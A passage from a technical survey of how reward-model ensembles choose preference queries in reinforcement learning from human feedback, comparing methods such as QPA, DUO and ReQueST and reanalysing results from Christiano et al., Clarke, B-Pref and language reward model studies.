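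The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation. Ten queries with two possible answers each have 1,024 combinations of answers, and fifty queries have more than 10¹⁵. Kirsch and colleagues sample 10,000 combinations when there are too many to list. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) replaces the calculation with a faster approximation intended for large batches.

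A small ensemble also limits the joint score, because no set of answers can give more than log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits about which of three members is right. After a few well-chosen queries, the score is close to this ceiling and barely differs among the remaining candidates. Joint scoring still worked well on the repeated digits, where Kirsch and colleagues used ten random variants of one network, with a ceiling of 3.3 bits for ten images. But that was image classification, and the ceiling for three reward models is much lower.

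Clustering avoids the joint calculation. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) compares several methods for robots whose rewards depend on a short list of features. One groups the most informative candidates into as many clusters as the batch has places and takes each cluster's medoid, its most central query. A stricter version first discards every query that is not on the outer boundary of the set, then clusters the rest, which pushes the chosen queries further apart. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) adds that the boundary rule suits problems with many features relative to the batch size, because most clusters then have queries on the boundary. Another method, successive elimination, compares queries in pairs and drops one from each pair according to the entropy of the answers.

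All of these need a measure of distance between queries, which is easy to define with five hand-made features and much harder with raw video. A coverage rule also needs one, but instead of using disagreement, it selects behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, include such a rule and consider it especially helpful early on, when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor.

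### Pairs that people cannot judge

The ensemble may also disagree about a pair because no one could say which clip is better. Discarding "can't tell" answers, as the 2017 system did, keeps bad labels out of the training data. But the members learn nothing from a discarded query, so they still disagree about it, and similar pairs keep getting high scores. A tie reduces the disagreement, because its label of 1/2 pulls every member's prediction toward 0.5.

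Suppose 5% of candidates are impossible to judge and they all score higher on disagreement than the rest. With ten candidates per query, they fill half of every batch, so each usable label takes two questions on average. Random selection would waste only 5% of questions. This is a worst case, but the ensemble members have no labels on such clips to make them agree, so it is reasonable to expect some effect in this direction.

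One remedy is to adjust the length of the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and they chose the shortest clips for which this was true. The reward model also learned more from each comparison when clips were longer, though less per frame.

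Another option is to let people skip queries, as long as the experimenter counts the time they spend on them. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allowed skips in a small test with two human labellers but left skipped queries out of the total. That rule would understate the labelling effort for a method that produced many confusing pairs. Experiments with a synthetic labeller usually cannot show this problem, because a program that adds up a known reward can answer almost any query.

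### Pairs that no longer matter to the policy

Hu and colleagues mainly study a different failure, which they call query-policy misalignment. Many later systems learn off-policy, meaning that the agent keeps learning from behaviour that older versions of its policy produced. PEBBLE does this, and it draws its queries from a similar store of past behaviour. A pair from an hour ago may show two kinds of stumble that the agent no longer makes. The human's answer may well improve the reward model on average, but it does little for an agent that has already learned to walk.

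The first demonstration of picking segments from the policy's latest behaviour used an agent that had to cross a square to reach a far corner. The labeller answered only eight queries, each comparing two five-step segments. Both random selection and disagreement sampling tended to pick segments from places the current policy rarely visited. Picking from the latest behaviour avoided this, and the agent learned faster.

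In a second test, on three simulated walking and running tasks, the researchers measured how probable the actions in the chosen segments were under the current policy. The probabilities were low for PEBBLE's queries. When the researchers changed only the selection rule, so that queries came from recent behaviour, both the probabilities and the agents' performance rose.

The full method, QPA, has no ensemble. It trains one reward model and draws random pairs from the last few trajectories, usually ten, whereas PEBBLE's store holds 100. The next table compares QPA with a version of PEBBLE that chooses queries by disagreement among three reward models. The values are means and standard deviations over five runs, and a program answered the queries.

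| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE, disagreement | QPA, random recent pairs | Agent given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door open, 3,000 (% success) | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

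The gap is large for Walker walk and well within the noise for Door open. It also overstates the effect of choosing different queries, because QPA makes two other changes. It draws half of the agent's training experience from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs that share its label. The test that changed only the selection rule is better evidence, but it covers just three tasks.

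Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward over the situations the current policy visits, α the average error in the agent's estimate of long-term value under that learned reward, and γ the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Then the error in the value that the agent assigns to its own behaviour is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

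With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, this is 100ε + α. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the formula. But the bound concerns only how well the agent values what it already does. To improve, the agent must also recognise better behaviour when it finds it, and labels about walking may be of little help in judging the first few running strides. Hu and colleagues rely on the agent's exploration to bring new behaviour into the recent trajectories, where the next queries can cover it. When they drew 20% or 50% of queries from the whole store instead, performance fell.

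A pool limited to recent behaviour can also be too narrow. A store of five trajectories did not always do better than a store of ten. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because pairs from so small a store look alike, which is the same near-duplicate problem.

The misalignment argument does not explain every failure of disagreement sampling. Random selection from old behaviour has the same problem, so the cause is the pool and not the disagreement score. Hu and colleagues also note that the problem does not arise for on-policy methods, which learn only from what the current policy does. The 2017 system was on-policy, and disagreement sampling still worsened its performance on some tasks. Those failures need another explanation, such as noisy scores or redundant batches.

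### DUO: three filters in a row

If the candidate pool is the problem, a designer can fix it and keep the ensemble. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on PEBBLE to find queries that are diverse, uncertain and on-policy.

The on-policy step comes first. For each stored trajectory the system adds up the log probabilities that the current policy would take the recorded actions:

O(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

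It then measures how many standard deviations this sum lies above the average for the store and samples trajectories in proportion to that number, with a weight of zero for any trajectory below the average. For example, if the average is −500 and the standard deviation is 100, trajectories with sums of −300, −400 and −600 get weights of 2, 1 and 0. Unlike a cut-off by age, this rule can keep an old trajectory that still resembles the agent's current behaviour.

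The uncertainty step discards every pair on which all members favour the same clip. It ranks the rest by the highest predicted probability minus the lowest. Predictions of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 score 0.80. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 pass the filter but score only 0.02, which avoids the main defect of vote variance. Predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 drop out, as they would under vote variance.

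Feng and colleagues argue that this range suits small ensembles, but with three members it produces nearly the same ranking as the older measure, the standard deviation. For a given range, the standard deviation of three predictions varies by at most 15%, depending on where the middle one falls. Any large gain must therefore come from the other steps.

To make the batch diverse, the system describes each query by the predicted reward difference between its two clips at every time step, so a 50-step query becomes a list of 50 numbers. A standard clustering method groups these lists, and the labeller sees the query nearest the centre of each group. Feng and colleagues chose predicted rewards over body positions because an agent can fail in many different-looking ways, and the reward model would learn little from a batch that covered them all. But two queries about different mistakes count as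 duplicates if the current reward model predicts similar reward differences for them.

The system sets the number of clusters anew each time, so a session often has fewer questions than the schedule allows. The same budget lasts longer as a result, and more of the labels cover behaviour from late in training.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four methods derived from it, including QPA, on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks. A program labeled the queries, with budgets from 200 to 10,000 queries and five runs per task. DUO finished ahead on most tasks. Its lead was clear on Quadruped walk, where with 1,000 queries it came close to an agent trained on the true reward. It fell slightly behind QPA on Cheetah run. On Door open, all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO used about 2,760 queries. The paper gives the full budget for that task as 4,000 in one place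 and 5,000 in another, so DUO used either 31% or 45% fewer queries than the full budget.

Part of the advantage comes from the schedule. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similarly long period on Quadruped walk, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of the three steps made DUO worse. DUO also kept its lead with four of the five kinds of imperfect synthetic labeller the researchers tried. QPA did slightly better with the fifth, an important exception because that labeller sometimes gives wrong answers, as people do.

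The comparison with QPA is the most useful for judging the ensemble, because QPA has no ensemble and picks recent pairs at random. DUO's lead on most tasks suggests that choosing queries by disagreement can help once the pool contains relevant behaviour. However, the two systems differ in several other ways, which could also explain the lead.

A single test with a human is consistent with this. One person who already knew the task answered 150 queries each for DUO and PEBBLE, trying to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up.

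### Inventing the query

All of these methods can only choose among things the agent has done. If it has never driven off the road, no pool contains a clip of it doing so. Reddy and colleagues construct the behaviour instead. Their system, ReQueST, first lets random policies explore and trains a generative model on the results. One part of this model produces plausible starting situations and another predicts what each action leads to. The system then searches for an imaginary trajectory τ that maximises

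J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the trajectory would be as a query, and p(τ) is its probability under the generative model.

One version of J is ensemble disagreement, the average divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. This equals the BALD score for each step. Another version is the novelty rule described above. Two more favour trajectories with very high and very low predicted reward, respectively. The high ones can expose reward hacking, in which the reward model gives a good score to bad behaviour. The low ones provide examples of danger without the agent having to experience it. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two clips, though Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons would work in principle.

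In a navigation task with a simulated user, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent trained with it never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. Imagined examples should help most when the starting situations differ between training and test environments, as they did here. In the usual loop, the agent stays in one environment and gets new labels as it learns, so the advantage may be smaller.

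Synthesis adds a lot of computation. The system has to train the generative model before the first query. Each query then takes a many-step optimisation, and every step runs forward and backward through the dynamics model and all the reward models to compute a gradient. By contrast, scoring ten candidate pairs with a three-member ensemble takes at most 60 single-clip evaluations and no search. For images, Reddy and colleagues reduce the work by searching over short codes that a decoder turns into pictures.

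The search also tends to produce strange questions. Neural networks often disagree most about inputs that resemble nothing real, and an optimiser will find such inputs unless something stops it. The constant λ is meant to prevent this. Suppose a strange imagined trajectory has a usefulness of 0.9 and a log probability of −120, and a more ordinary one has 0.5 and −40. With λ = 0.001 they total 0.78 and 0.46, so the system shows the strange one, but with λ = 0.01 they total −0.3 and 0.1, so it shows the ordinary one. Reddy and colleagues warn that λ = 0 can give queries that the user cannot understand, while a high λ keeps the search from reaching the unusual cases that justify it. Even a clear query may mislead, because an error in the dynamics model can show the user an outcome that would never happen.

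Robot arms are an easier case. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) also trains an ensemble and generates trajectories for a person to rank, choosing those whose ranking should most reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Engineers know the geometry of an arm in advance, so the robot can carry out a generated path in front of the person, even if the motion looks odd.

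## Results in simulated robots and games

The most direct test of disagreement sampling is to train the same system twice, once with queries chosen by disagreement and once with random ones. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 in a set of ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. A program with access to the true reward answered every query. Each robotics result averages five runs with 700 labels, and each Atari result averages three runs with 5,500 labels.

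### What the 2017 ablation isolates

Two of the ablations concern the ensemble. One keeps all three reward models and still averages their scores for the agent, but draws queries at random. The other trains a single reward model and also draws queries at random, because disagreement can't be measured with only one model.

The full system and the random-query version differ only in how they select queries, so comparing them measures the value of selection. Comparing the random-query version with the single model measures the value of averaging several reward models. An experimenter who compared only the full system with the single model would mix the two effects. If, for example, the full system scored 90, the random-query version 85 and the single model 70, the experimenter would credit selection with all 20 points, when selection contributed 5 and averaging contributed 15.

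Query selection also adds less when the agent is already close to the best score it can reach. On the eight robotics tasks, the full system with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 it did slightly better. Better queries could therefore make the robots learn faster, but could hardly raise their final scores.

Results varied more across the seven Atari games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the game's own score, so the remaining 2,200 labels could add little. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agent got near that level but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never reached that level, which left the most room for better queries. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent has to overtake other cars, but an agent exploring at random seldom manages it, so the pool rarely contains a successful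 pass to ask about.

Selection also couldn't help much with the earliest labels, because the reward models had learned little or nothing by then. These labels, collected on behavior from an untrained policy, made up a quarter of the robotics labels and 500 of the 5,500 Atari labels, so the final comparison dilutes any benefit from choosing the later ones.

### Three readings of the same curves

The 2017 paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. The only conclusion in its text about selecting queries by disagreement is that this impaired performance on some tasks.

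A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, six of them from the 2017 set. They went back to choosing clips at random because, they wrote, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed updates to the reward model. Three of them (Leike, Legg and Amodei) had also co-written the 2017 paper. Gleave and Irving described the 2017 results more favourably in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), which is mainly about text. They wrote that selection had helped in about three quarters of the 2017 tasks. Irving had also co-written the 2018 paper.

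These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a method can help slightly on three quarters of the tasks and hurt more on the rest, leaving an average benefit close to zero. The count of three quarters is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If selection made no difference, it would have an even chance of coming out ahead on each task, and it would come out ahead on at least 11 of 15 tasks about 6% of the time.

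The curves best support the paper's own modest claim that choosing queries by disagreement did not help reliably, and that on some tasks the agent did better without it. Those losses may be partly luck, because an average of three or five runs can easily put the worse method ahead.

### Seven possible causes

Christiano and colleagues suspected that their measure of uncertainty was too crude, but they did not test this. Clarke tested it in an Oxford MSc dissertation that has not been peer reviewed. He listed seven possible causes of the mixed results and tried to eliminate them one at a time.

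| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models keep training from old weights, which favours early labels | CartPole, 20 runs | Retraining from scratch helped BALD and random selection alike |
| Batches are too large | CartPole, 6 runs with batches of 1 and 20 runs with batches of 10 | BALD needed fewer labels with batches of 1 |
| The acquisition function is a poor choice | CartPole, four functions, 20 runs each | No significant gain over random selection |
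| An ensemble is the wrong source of uncertainty | CartPole, ensemble and dropout, 20 runs each | No significant gain over random selection |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | CartPole with a duplicated pair in the pool, 20 runs | BALD coped with the duplicates and random selection did not |
| The reward is too easy to learn | Gridworld without lava, 1 run | No gain over random selection |
| Informative behaviour is too rare | Gridworld with lava, 3 runs | Selection beat random selection |

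In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Clarke used a program to answer the queries and measured how many labels each method needed before the agent reached the standard score for solving the task. In his first comparison, with 40 runs per method, he found no significant difference between BALD and random selection.

Clarke then looked for flaws in the procedure. The 2017 system kept training the same networks as labels arrived, so the oldest labels had the most influence on the weights. On Atari, it limited this effect by keeping only the latest 3,000 labels. Clarke instead restarted the reward models from new random weights after every batch. This improved both methods, so it was a better way to train a reward model, but it did not explain why selecting queries by disagreement brought no advantage.

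Smaller batches helped BALD, which fits the problem of near-duplicates in a batch. Clarke therefore combined fresh retraining with batches of one and tried four acquisition functions: BALD, the standard deviation of the predictions, entropy, and the variation ratio. The last of these is

1 − max(p̄, 1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction. With only two possible answers, this ranks queries in the same order as entropy, because both scores rise as p̄ approaches 0.5. The experiment therefore compared three different rankings, not four.

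Clarke also replaced the ensemble with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network so that repeated predictions differ. To make the comparison fair, he ran random selection with both a single reward model and an ensemble. None of the combinations differed significantly from random selection. In CartPole, a more sophisticated score did not fix the problem suspected in 2017.

### A pool full of copies

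Clarke tested whether the disagreement scores contained any useful information by adding duplicates to the candidate pool. For every five labels, he drew 50 candidate pairs and added 50 exact copies of one of them. Random selection then chooses that pair for about half the questions. Selection by a useful disagreement score should choose it at most once, because the first answer removes most of the ensemble members' disagreement about it.

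The copies did not significantly harm BALD, while random selection did poorly. That rules out the worst failures, such as a bug that makes the scores meaningless. But the test is easy, because the ensemble only has to recognise a pair it has just trained on. In normal use it has to rank pairs that no member has trained on, and it could pass the duplicate test while ranking those badly.

A second measurement, however, suggested that the BALD scores were unreliable. Their average should have been lower in the pool with copies than in the ordinary pool, because copies carry no new information once one of them has a label. Over four runs, it was higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.06.

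Clarke concluded that the estimates were poor because CartPole needs so few labels; his agents solved it with about 30. He pointed to an image-classification experiment by Gal, Islam and Ghahramani in which BALD had no clear advantage over random selection until about the 50th label, by which point Clarke's agents had already solved CartPole.

### Lava and rare rewards

A harder task should then show a gain. Clarke built a four-by-four grid where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the version with lava, the agent loses 1 point if it steps on a certain cell, and the episode ends. The agent counts as successful if its average reward is above 0.95 over 100 episodes.

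Without lava, selecting queries by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. In 17% of clips, an agent moving at random earned a reward of 1, so the two clips in a random pair had different rewards 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). With lava, about 95% of clips had no reward, 1% reached the goal and 4% hit the lava. The two clips differed in reward in only about 10% of random pairs, and in almost all the other pairs neither clip reached the goal or hit the lava.

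This time, choosing by BALD or by standard deviation needed fewer labels than random selection. The pool had ten candidates for each query, and a short calculation shows why this task suited it. Suppose a share r of all pairs is informative and the score identifies them perfectly. The share of informative pairs rises from r under random selection to min(1, 10r), an increase of

min(1, 10r) − r

The increase is largest when r is 10%, where selection makes every question informative, compared with one in ten under random selection. The lava grid was very close to the best case for a pool of this size, at least at the start of training. As the agent improves, its clips reach the goal more often and the shares change.

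The variation ratio did much worse than the standard deviation, which surprised Clarke. Ties between clips may explain the difference. Once the ensemble members have learned that two uneventful clips are equally good, they all predict 0.5 for that pair. The variation ratio, like entropy, then gives the pair its highest possible score, while standard deviation and BALD give it zero. This weakness can therefore affect results even when the labeller makes no mistakes.

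The gain was measured in only three runs. Clarke also changed the clip length to a single step for the lava experiment, so the lava was not the only difference between the two grids. BALD did worse with batches of ten, as it had in CartPole. Random selection with an ensemble seemed to do worse than random selection with one model, which is odd if averaging makes the reward more reliable.

From these results Clarke drew up conditions for success:

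1. If a small number of labels is enough to learn the task, selection is unlikely to help, because the uncertainty estimates are still poor.
2. If the task needs more labels but the agent rarely does anything informative, selection will not help either, because the pool contains almost nothing worth asking about. Random selection is also likely to fail.
3. If the task needs more labels and some informative pairs do reach the pool, selection should beat random queries.

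The third condition is a prediction based on one small grid, and Clarke was unsure how far it would apply to more complex tasks.

### A gain on a four-legged robot

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing queries on a much harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot called Quadruped learns to walk. The task is one of four in their benchmark, along with another walking task and two robot-arm tasks. They used PEBBLE to train the robot ten times with each selection method, on a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 labels collected in batches of 100 or 200.

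The methods were random selection, disagreement among three reward models, the entropy of one model's prediction, and coverage, which picks pairs of clips as different as possible from the other pairs in the batch. Two hybrids kept the most uncertain candidates and then chose a varied batch from them. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage was no better than random selection and took longer to run.

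Spreading out the batch did not help, which is surprising because near-duplicates should be common in batches of 200. The distance measure may explain this. The system joined all the body positions in each query into one long list of numbers and took the straight-line distance between lists. Two clips of the same step can be far apart by this measure if one starts slightly later.

The researchers also counted ties, using a synthetic labeller that calls a tie when two clips have nearly equal reward. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other methods, yet their agents scored higher. A tie can be useful when the ensemble members disagree. Suppose one member predicts 0.9 and another 0.1. A clear answer pushes one of them with a slope of 0.9 and the other with a slope of 0.1. A tie has a target of 0.5 and pushes both with a slope of 0.4, which makes both predictions less confident.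 Ties are wasteful when the members already predict them, as in the lava grid.

PEBBLE may also have met Clarke's second condition better than the 2017 system did. Before the first query, it trains the agent to visit as many different states as possible, without any reward. Its first pool of clips therefore contains varied movement, whereas the 2017 system took its first clips from an untrained policy. This variety gives a disagreement score more to choose from, but it cannot directly explain the difference between the methods in the comparison, because all of them, including random selection, started from the same varied behaviour.

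Quadruped is only one of the benchmark's four tasks, and Lee and colleagues caution that the effects of design choices varied from task to task. In later work, PEBBLE with disagreement sampling did worse than QPA, which uses random pairs from recent behaviour. The Quadruped result therefore shows that disagreement can beat random selection from the same store of behaviour, but random selection from a better store is a stronger baseline.

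### Choosing from recorded behaviour

In all these experiments, the choice of queries changes the reward model, which changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the next pool. Learning from a fixed set of recordings removes this loop, because the pool never changes and the agent trains only after the reward model is finished. Shin and colleagues made the widest comparison in this setting in 2023, crossing two sources of uncertainty (an ensemble and dropout) with two scores (vote variance and BALD).

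The researchers first tested whether the reward mattered by replacing every reward with zero or with the same constant on 17 tasks from a standard collection of recordings. On 12 of the tasks, the agent did about as well as with the true reward, or only slightly worse. Their learning algorithm copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high reward. When all rewards are zero, every action gets the same weight and the agent imitates the recordings, which works well if the recorded behaviour was already good.

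Clarke had a similar problem with the two-link robot Acrobot. He spent a week on it before he found that an agent could sometimes solve the task with a reward model that had never been trained, and he discarded those results. Researchers can't use a task like this to tell whether one set of queries is better than another, because an agent can succeed even with a useless reward.

The next table gives the results for the five tasks on which the reward mattered. A score of 100 represents the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 represents that of a random policy. Each number is the mean of three runs in which a program supplied the labels.

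| Task | Random selection | Ensemble, vote variance | Ensemble, BALD | Dropout, vote variance | Dropout, BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

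Vote variance with an ensemble beat random selection on four of the five tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it won on all five, but the paper's results show random selection ahead by 21 points on merging traffic. Dropout did worse than random selection in almost every case, the exception being vote variance on the small maze. So the quality of the uncertainty estimate can matter more than the formula applied to it, and choosing queries with a poor estimate can work less well than choosing them at random.

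Even that conclusion depends on the algorithm used to train the agent. When Shin and colleagues used a different offline learning algorithm, dropout did better than the ensemble. They suspected that the query selection method interacts with the learning algorithm.

Vote variance's 25-point lead on the kitchen task is worth less than 0.1 on the task's own scale, because the agent trained on the true reward scored only 0.3. The kitchen task also accounts for all of BALD's apparent advantage over random selection. On the other four tasks, BALD with an ensemble averages 88.2, random selection 89.0, and vote variance 95.7.

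Some of the other leads depend on how one averages the three runs. Shin and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which here gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight and the best and worst runs one-sixth each. With it, vote variance's lead over random selection falls from 15.3 to 6.7 points on the small maze, from 14.8 to 0.8 on the medium maze, and from 17.6 to 2.3 on half-cheetah, but grows from 25.4 to 63.3 in the kitchen. Since the choice of average changes the results this much, a single unusual run probably has a large effect on them.

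The best evidence in this study for selecting queries by disagreement is that vote variance with an ensemble has a higher interquartile mean than random selection on all 15 tasks listed, including those on which reward mattered little. Seven of the leads are under 2 points, many of the tasks use the same two simulated robots, and the list leaves out merging traffic, where random selection had won. But chance alone would rarely produce a lead on every task, so selecting by disagreement probably has a modest real benefit.

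### Too few labels, or too many

Clarke's first condition implies that the advantage of selection should depend on how many labels the reward models already have. Shin and colleagues tested something close to this on half-cheetah by varying the number of random labels they collected before selection began. With 50 random labels, the agent scored 41.6 with disagreement sampling and 34.2 with random selection. Disagreement sampling also scored higher with 25 and 100, but by smaller margins. They suggested that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without selecting any more.

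This is consistent with disagreement-based selection helping mainly in the middle of training, when the reward models have enough data to guide the choice of queries but still have enough left to learn. The 2017 robotics tasks may have been near the end of that period, since 700 labels already brought the agents close to their maximum performance.

Disagreement sampling starts to help at different label counts in different tasks, so the number of labels alone is a poor guide to when a designer should start using it. In the mazes, it had a lead after only 10 or 15 labels in total, well below the 50 that Clarke took from image classification. A maze position and velocity take four numbers to describe, while an image takes thousands, so an ensemble probably needs fewer examples in the mazes before its disagreement is informative.

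Batch size only partly explains whether disagreement sampling beats random selection. In Clarke's CartPole experiment, BALD failed to beat random selection even with batches of one. On Quadruped, disagreement sampling beat random selection with batches of 100 and 200. Large batches waste some labels but can still produce a gain, and small batches don't guarantee one.

### How many runs a comparison needs

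Agents trained from preferences vary a great deal in performance between runs. Clarke found that even in CartPole, an agent sometimes did worse after the reward model had received more labels. Variation this large can hide a real benefit of choosing queries by disagreement, or make it look as if there is one when there isn't.

Suppose an experimenter compares two methods with an ordinary t-test at the 5% level, and the runs of each method have standard deviation s. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has to exceed

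t × s × √(2/n)

where t is the critical value for 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a realistic s, take Quadruped with 1,000 labels. In the results of Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE had a standard deviation of 301 points on this task, and the agent given the true reward scored 925.

| Runs per method | Experiments with this many runs | Gap needed, in standard deviations | Gap needed on Quadruped, in points |
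|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2017 Atari, lava grid, recorded behaviour | 2.3 | 682 |
| 5 | 2017 robotics | 1.5 | 439 |
| 10 | Quadruped comparison | 0.9 | 283 |
| 20 | Most CartPole comparisons | 0.6 | 193 |

Results on Quadruped vary so much that three runs could reveal only a very large benefit. Many tasks vary less, and a pattern across several tasks can be convincing even when no single result is. Still, it would be unwise to try to explain every reversal in the 2017 curves, because selection may have made no difference on some of the tasks where it seemed to hurt.

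Clarke's null result in CartPole rules out a large advantage for disagreement sampling, but with twenty runs, a gain of half a standard deviation would usually not have reached significance.

### Labellers that never make mistakes

The program that answered the queries in the 2017 ablation made no errors, so human error cannot explain why selection hurt there. Human error is a better reason to doubt the gains from selection, because disagreement sampling tends to choose pairs that are nearly equal, as the extra ties on Quadruped show, and people are least reliable on such pairs.

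Suppose two clips differ in true reward by 0.5, and a person chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The person picks the worse clip 38% of the time, whereas the program never does. If the reward model considers either clip equally likely to be better, the program's answer provides one bit of information and the person's provides 0.04 bits. For a pair with a gap of 5, the person is wrong less than 1% of the time, and their answer provides 0.94 bits. The program's answers are therefore equally informative for both pairs, while the person's answer is more than twenty times as informative for the pair with the larger gap.

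Perfect labels also hide the weakness of entropy as a way to choose queries. When the labeller never errs, a prediction near 0.5 usually means the model has not learned the answer yet, unless the pair is a tie. This may be why a single model's entropy worked as well as it did on Quadruped. With human labels, more of those predictions would reflect disagreement among labellers or careless labelling.

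Lee and colleagues simulated labellers with human failings. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however much better the other clip is. One follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and one gives more weight to the end of each clip. Others skip a query when neither clip shows anything good, or call a tie when the clips are nearly equal. Wrong answers often hurt performance badly. On Quadruped, labellers that could skip or call a tie were more useful than one that always named the better clip, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference. Every system in that part of the benchmark chose its queries by disagreement, so the results cannot show whether the errors would have done less harm with random queries.

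In the 2017 robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels generated by a program to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often matching the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels. These comparisons are rough, since each task had only one human-labelled run. All the runs chose queries by disagreement, so they do not compare that method with random queries.

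In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people taught an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. The version that used ensemble disagreement did best, scoring 122.6 on the task's own scale, compared with 134.6 for an agent given the true reward. For most participants, using their answers alone worked less well than pooling everyone's, which the researchers attributed to the larger pool. But each person had first answered 100 randomly chosen queries, and the system then selected from those. The study therefore tested which human answers were most useful for training, and the selection did not reduce the number of queries people had to answer.

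## Ensembles of language reward models

In the robot and game experiments, every reward model started from random weights and learned only from the labels. A language reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a vast amount of text, and a few thousand comparisons only adjust it. This changes the ensemble's members, the labels and the candidate pool.

### What changes with text

The members of an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained weights, each with a new random final layer. Before training on preference labels, they differ only in that layer, which holds a tiny share of the weights. Because they start with the same representation of a text, they tend to generalise from the same labels in similar ways.

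The labels are also noisier. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, put the usual agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random then agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), near the bottom of that range. If a reward model correctly predicts a 75/25 split but gives each response an equal chance of being the favourite, one person's answer provides 0.19 bits of information. It would provide a full bit if everyone agreed, so the same information takes about five times as many answers.

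With language models, the pool consists of prompts with sampled responses, and the designer can select prompts, responses or both. A model can write a hundred responses to one prompt, which gives 4,950 possible pairs. Collecting this many alternatives is harder with a robot, because it can't easily return to the same situation a hundred times.

Prompts also make disagreement harder to measure. Adding a constant to a member's scores still doesn't change its predicted preferences, but the constant can now differ from prompt to prompt. Members may therefore score the same response very differently while agreeing completely about which response is better. Measuring the spread of their predicted preference probabilities avoids this problem.

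### A null result on summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested disagreement sampling on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. People had already labelled the 92,858 pairs in the training set, but the system saw a pair's label only after selecting that pair. The researchers could therefore use real human answers without collecting new ones. They warn that their results may understate how much selection can help, because the system could not generate new pairs.

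Each ensemble member started as a copy of a small, 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's pretrained Gopher model, with its own randomly initialized final layer. Gleave and Irving then trained all the layers. To make the members differ more, they gave each label a weight of either 2 or 0 in each member's training, with equal probability. Each member therefore learned from about half of the labels, compared with 63% under the standard bootstrap.

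The budget was 4,096 labels. For each one, the system drew 16 pairs at random and kept the best according to one of these rules:

- Variance takes the pair with the widest spread in the members' predicted probabilities, as in disagreement sampling.
- Thompson sampling picks one member at random and takes the candidate for which that member predicts the highest reward. The general idea dates from 1933: draw one plausible model of the world and act as if it were true.
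- Uncertainty sampling takes the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, and needs only one model.
- Random selection takes any of the 16.

Over five random seeds, no rule significantly beat random selection in predicting human choices on new Reddit summaries. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and on summaries of news articles, which the models had not trained on.

Better query selection had little room to improve the result. When Gleave and Irving trained the same model on the full training set, with 23 times as many labels, it agreed with the labellers on 61.8% of test pairs, give or take 3 points, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that saved a fifth or a quarter of the labels might have changed the accuracy too little to detect with five seeds, so the experiment is strong evidence against a large gain but weak evidence against a small one.

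### Does disagreement predict error?

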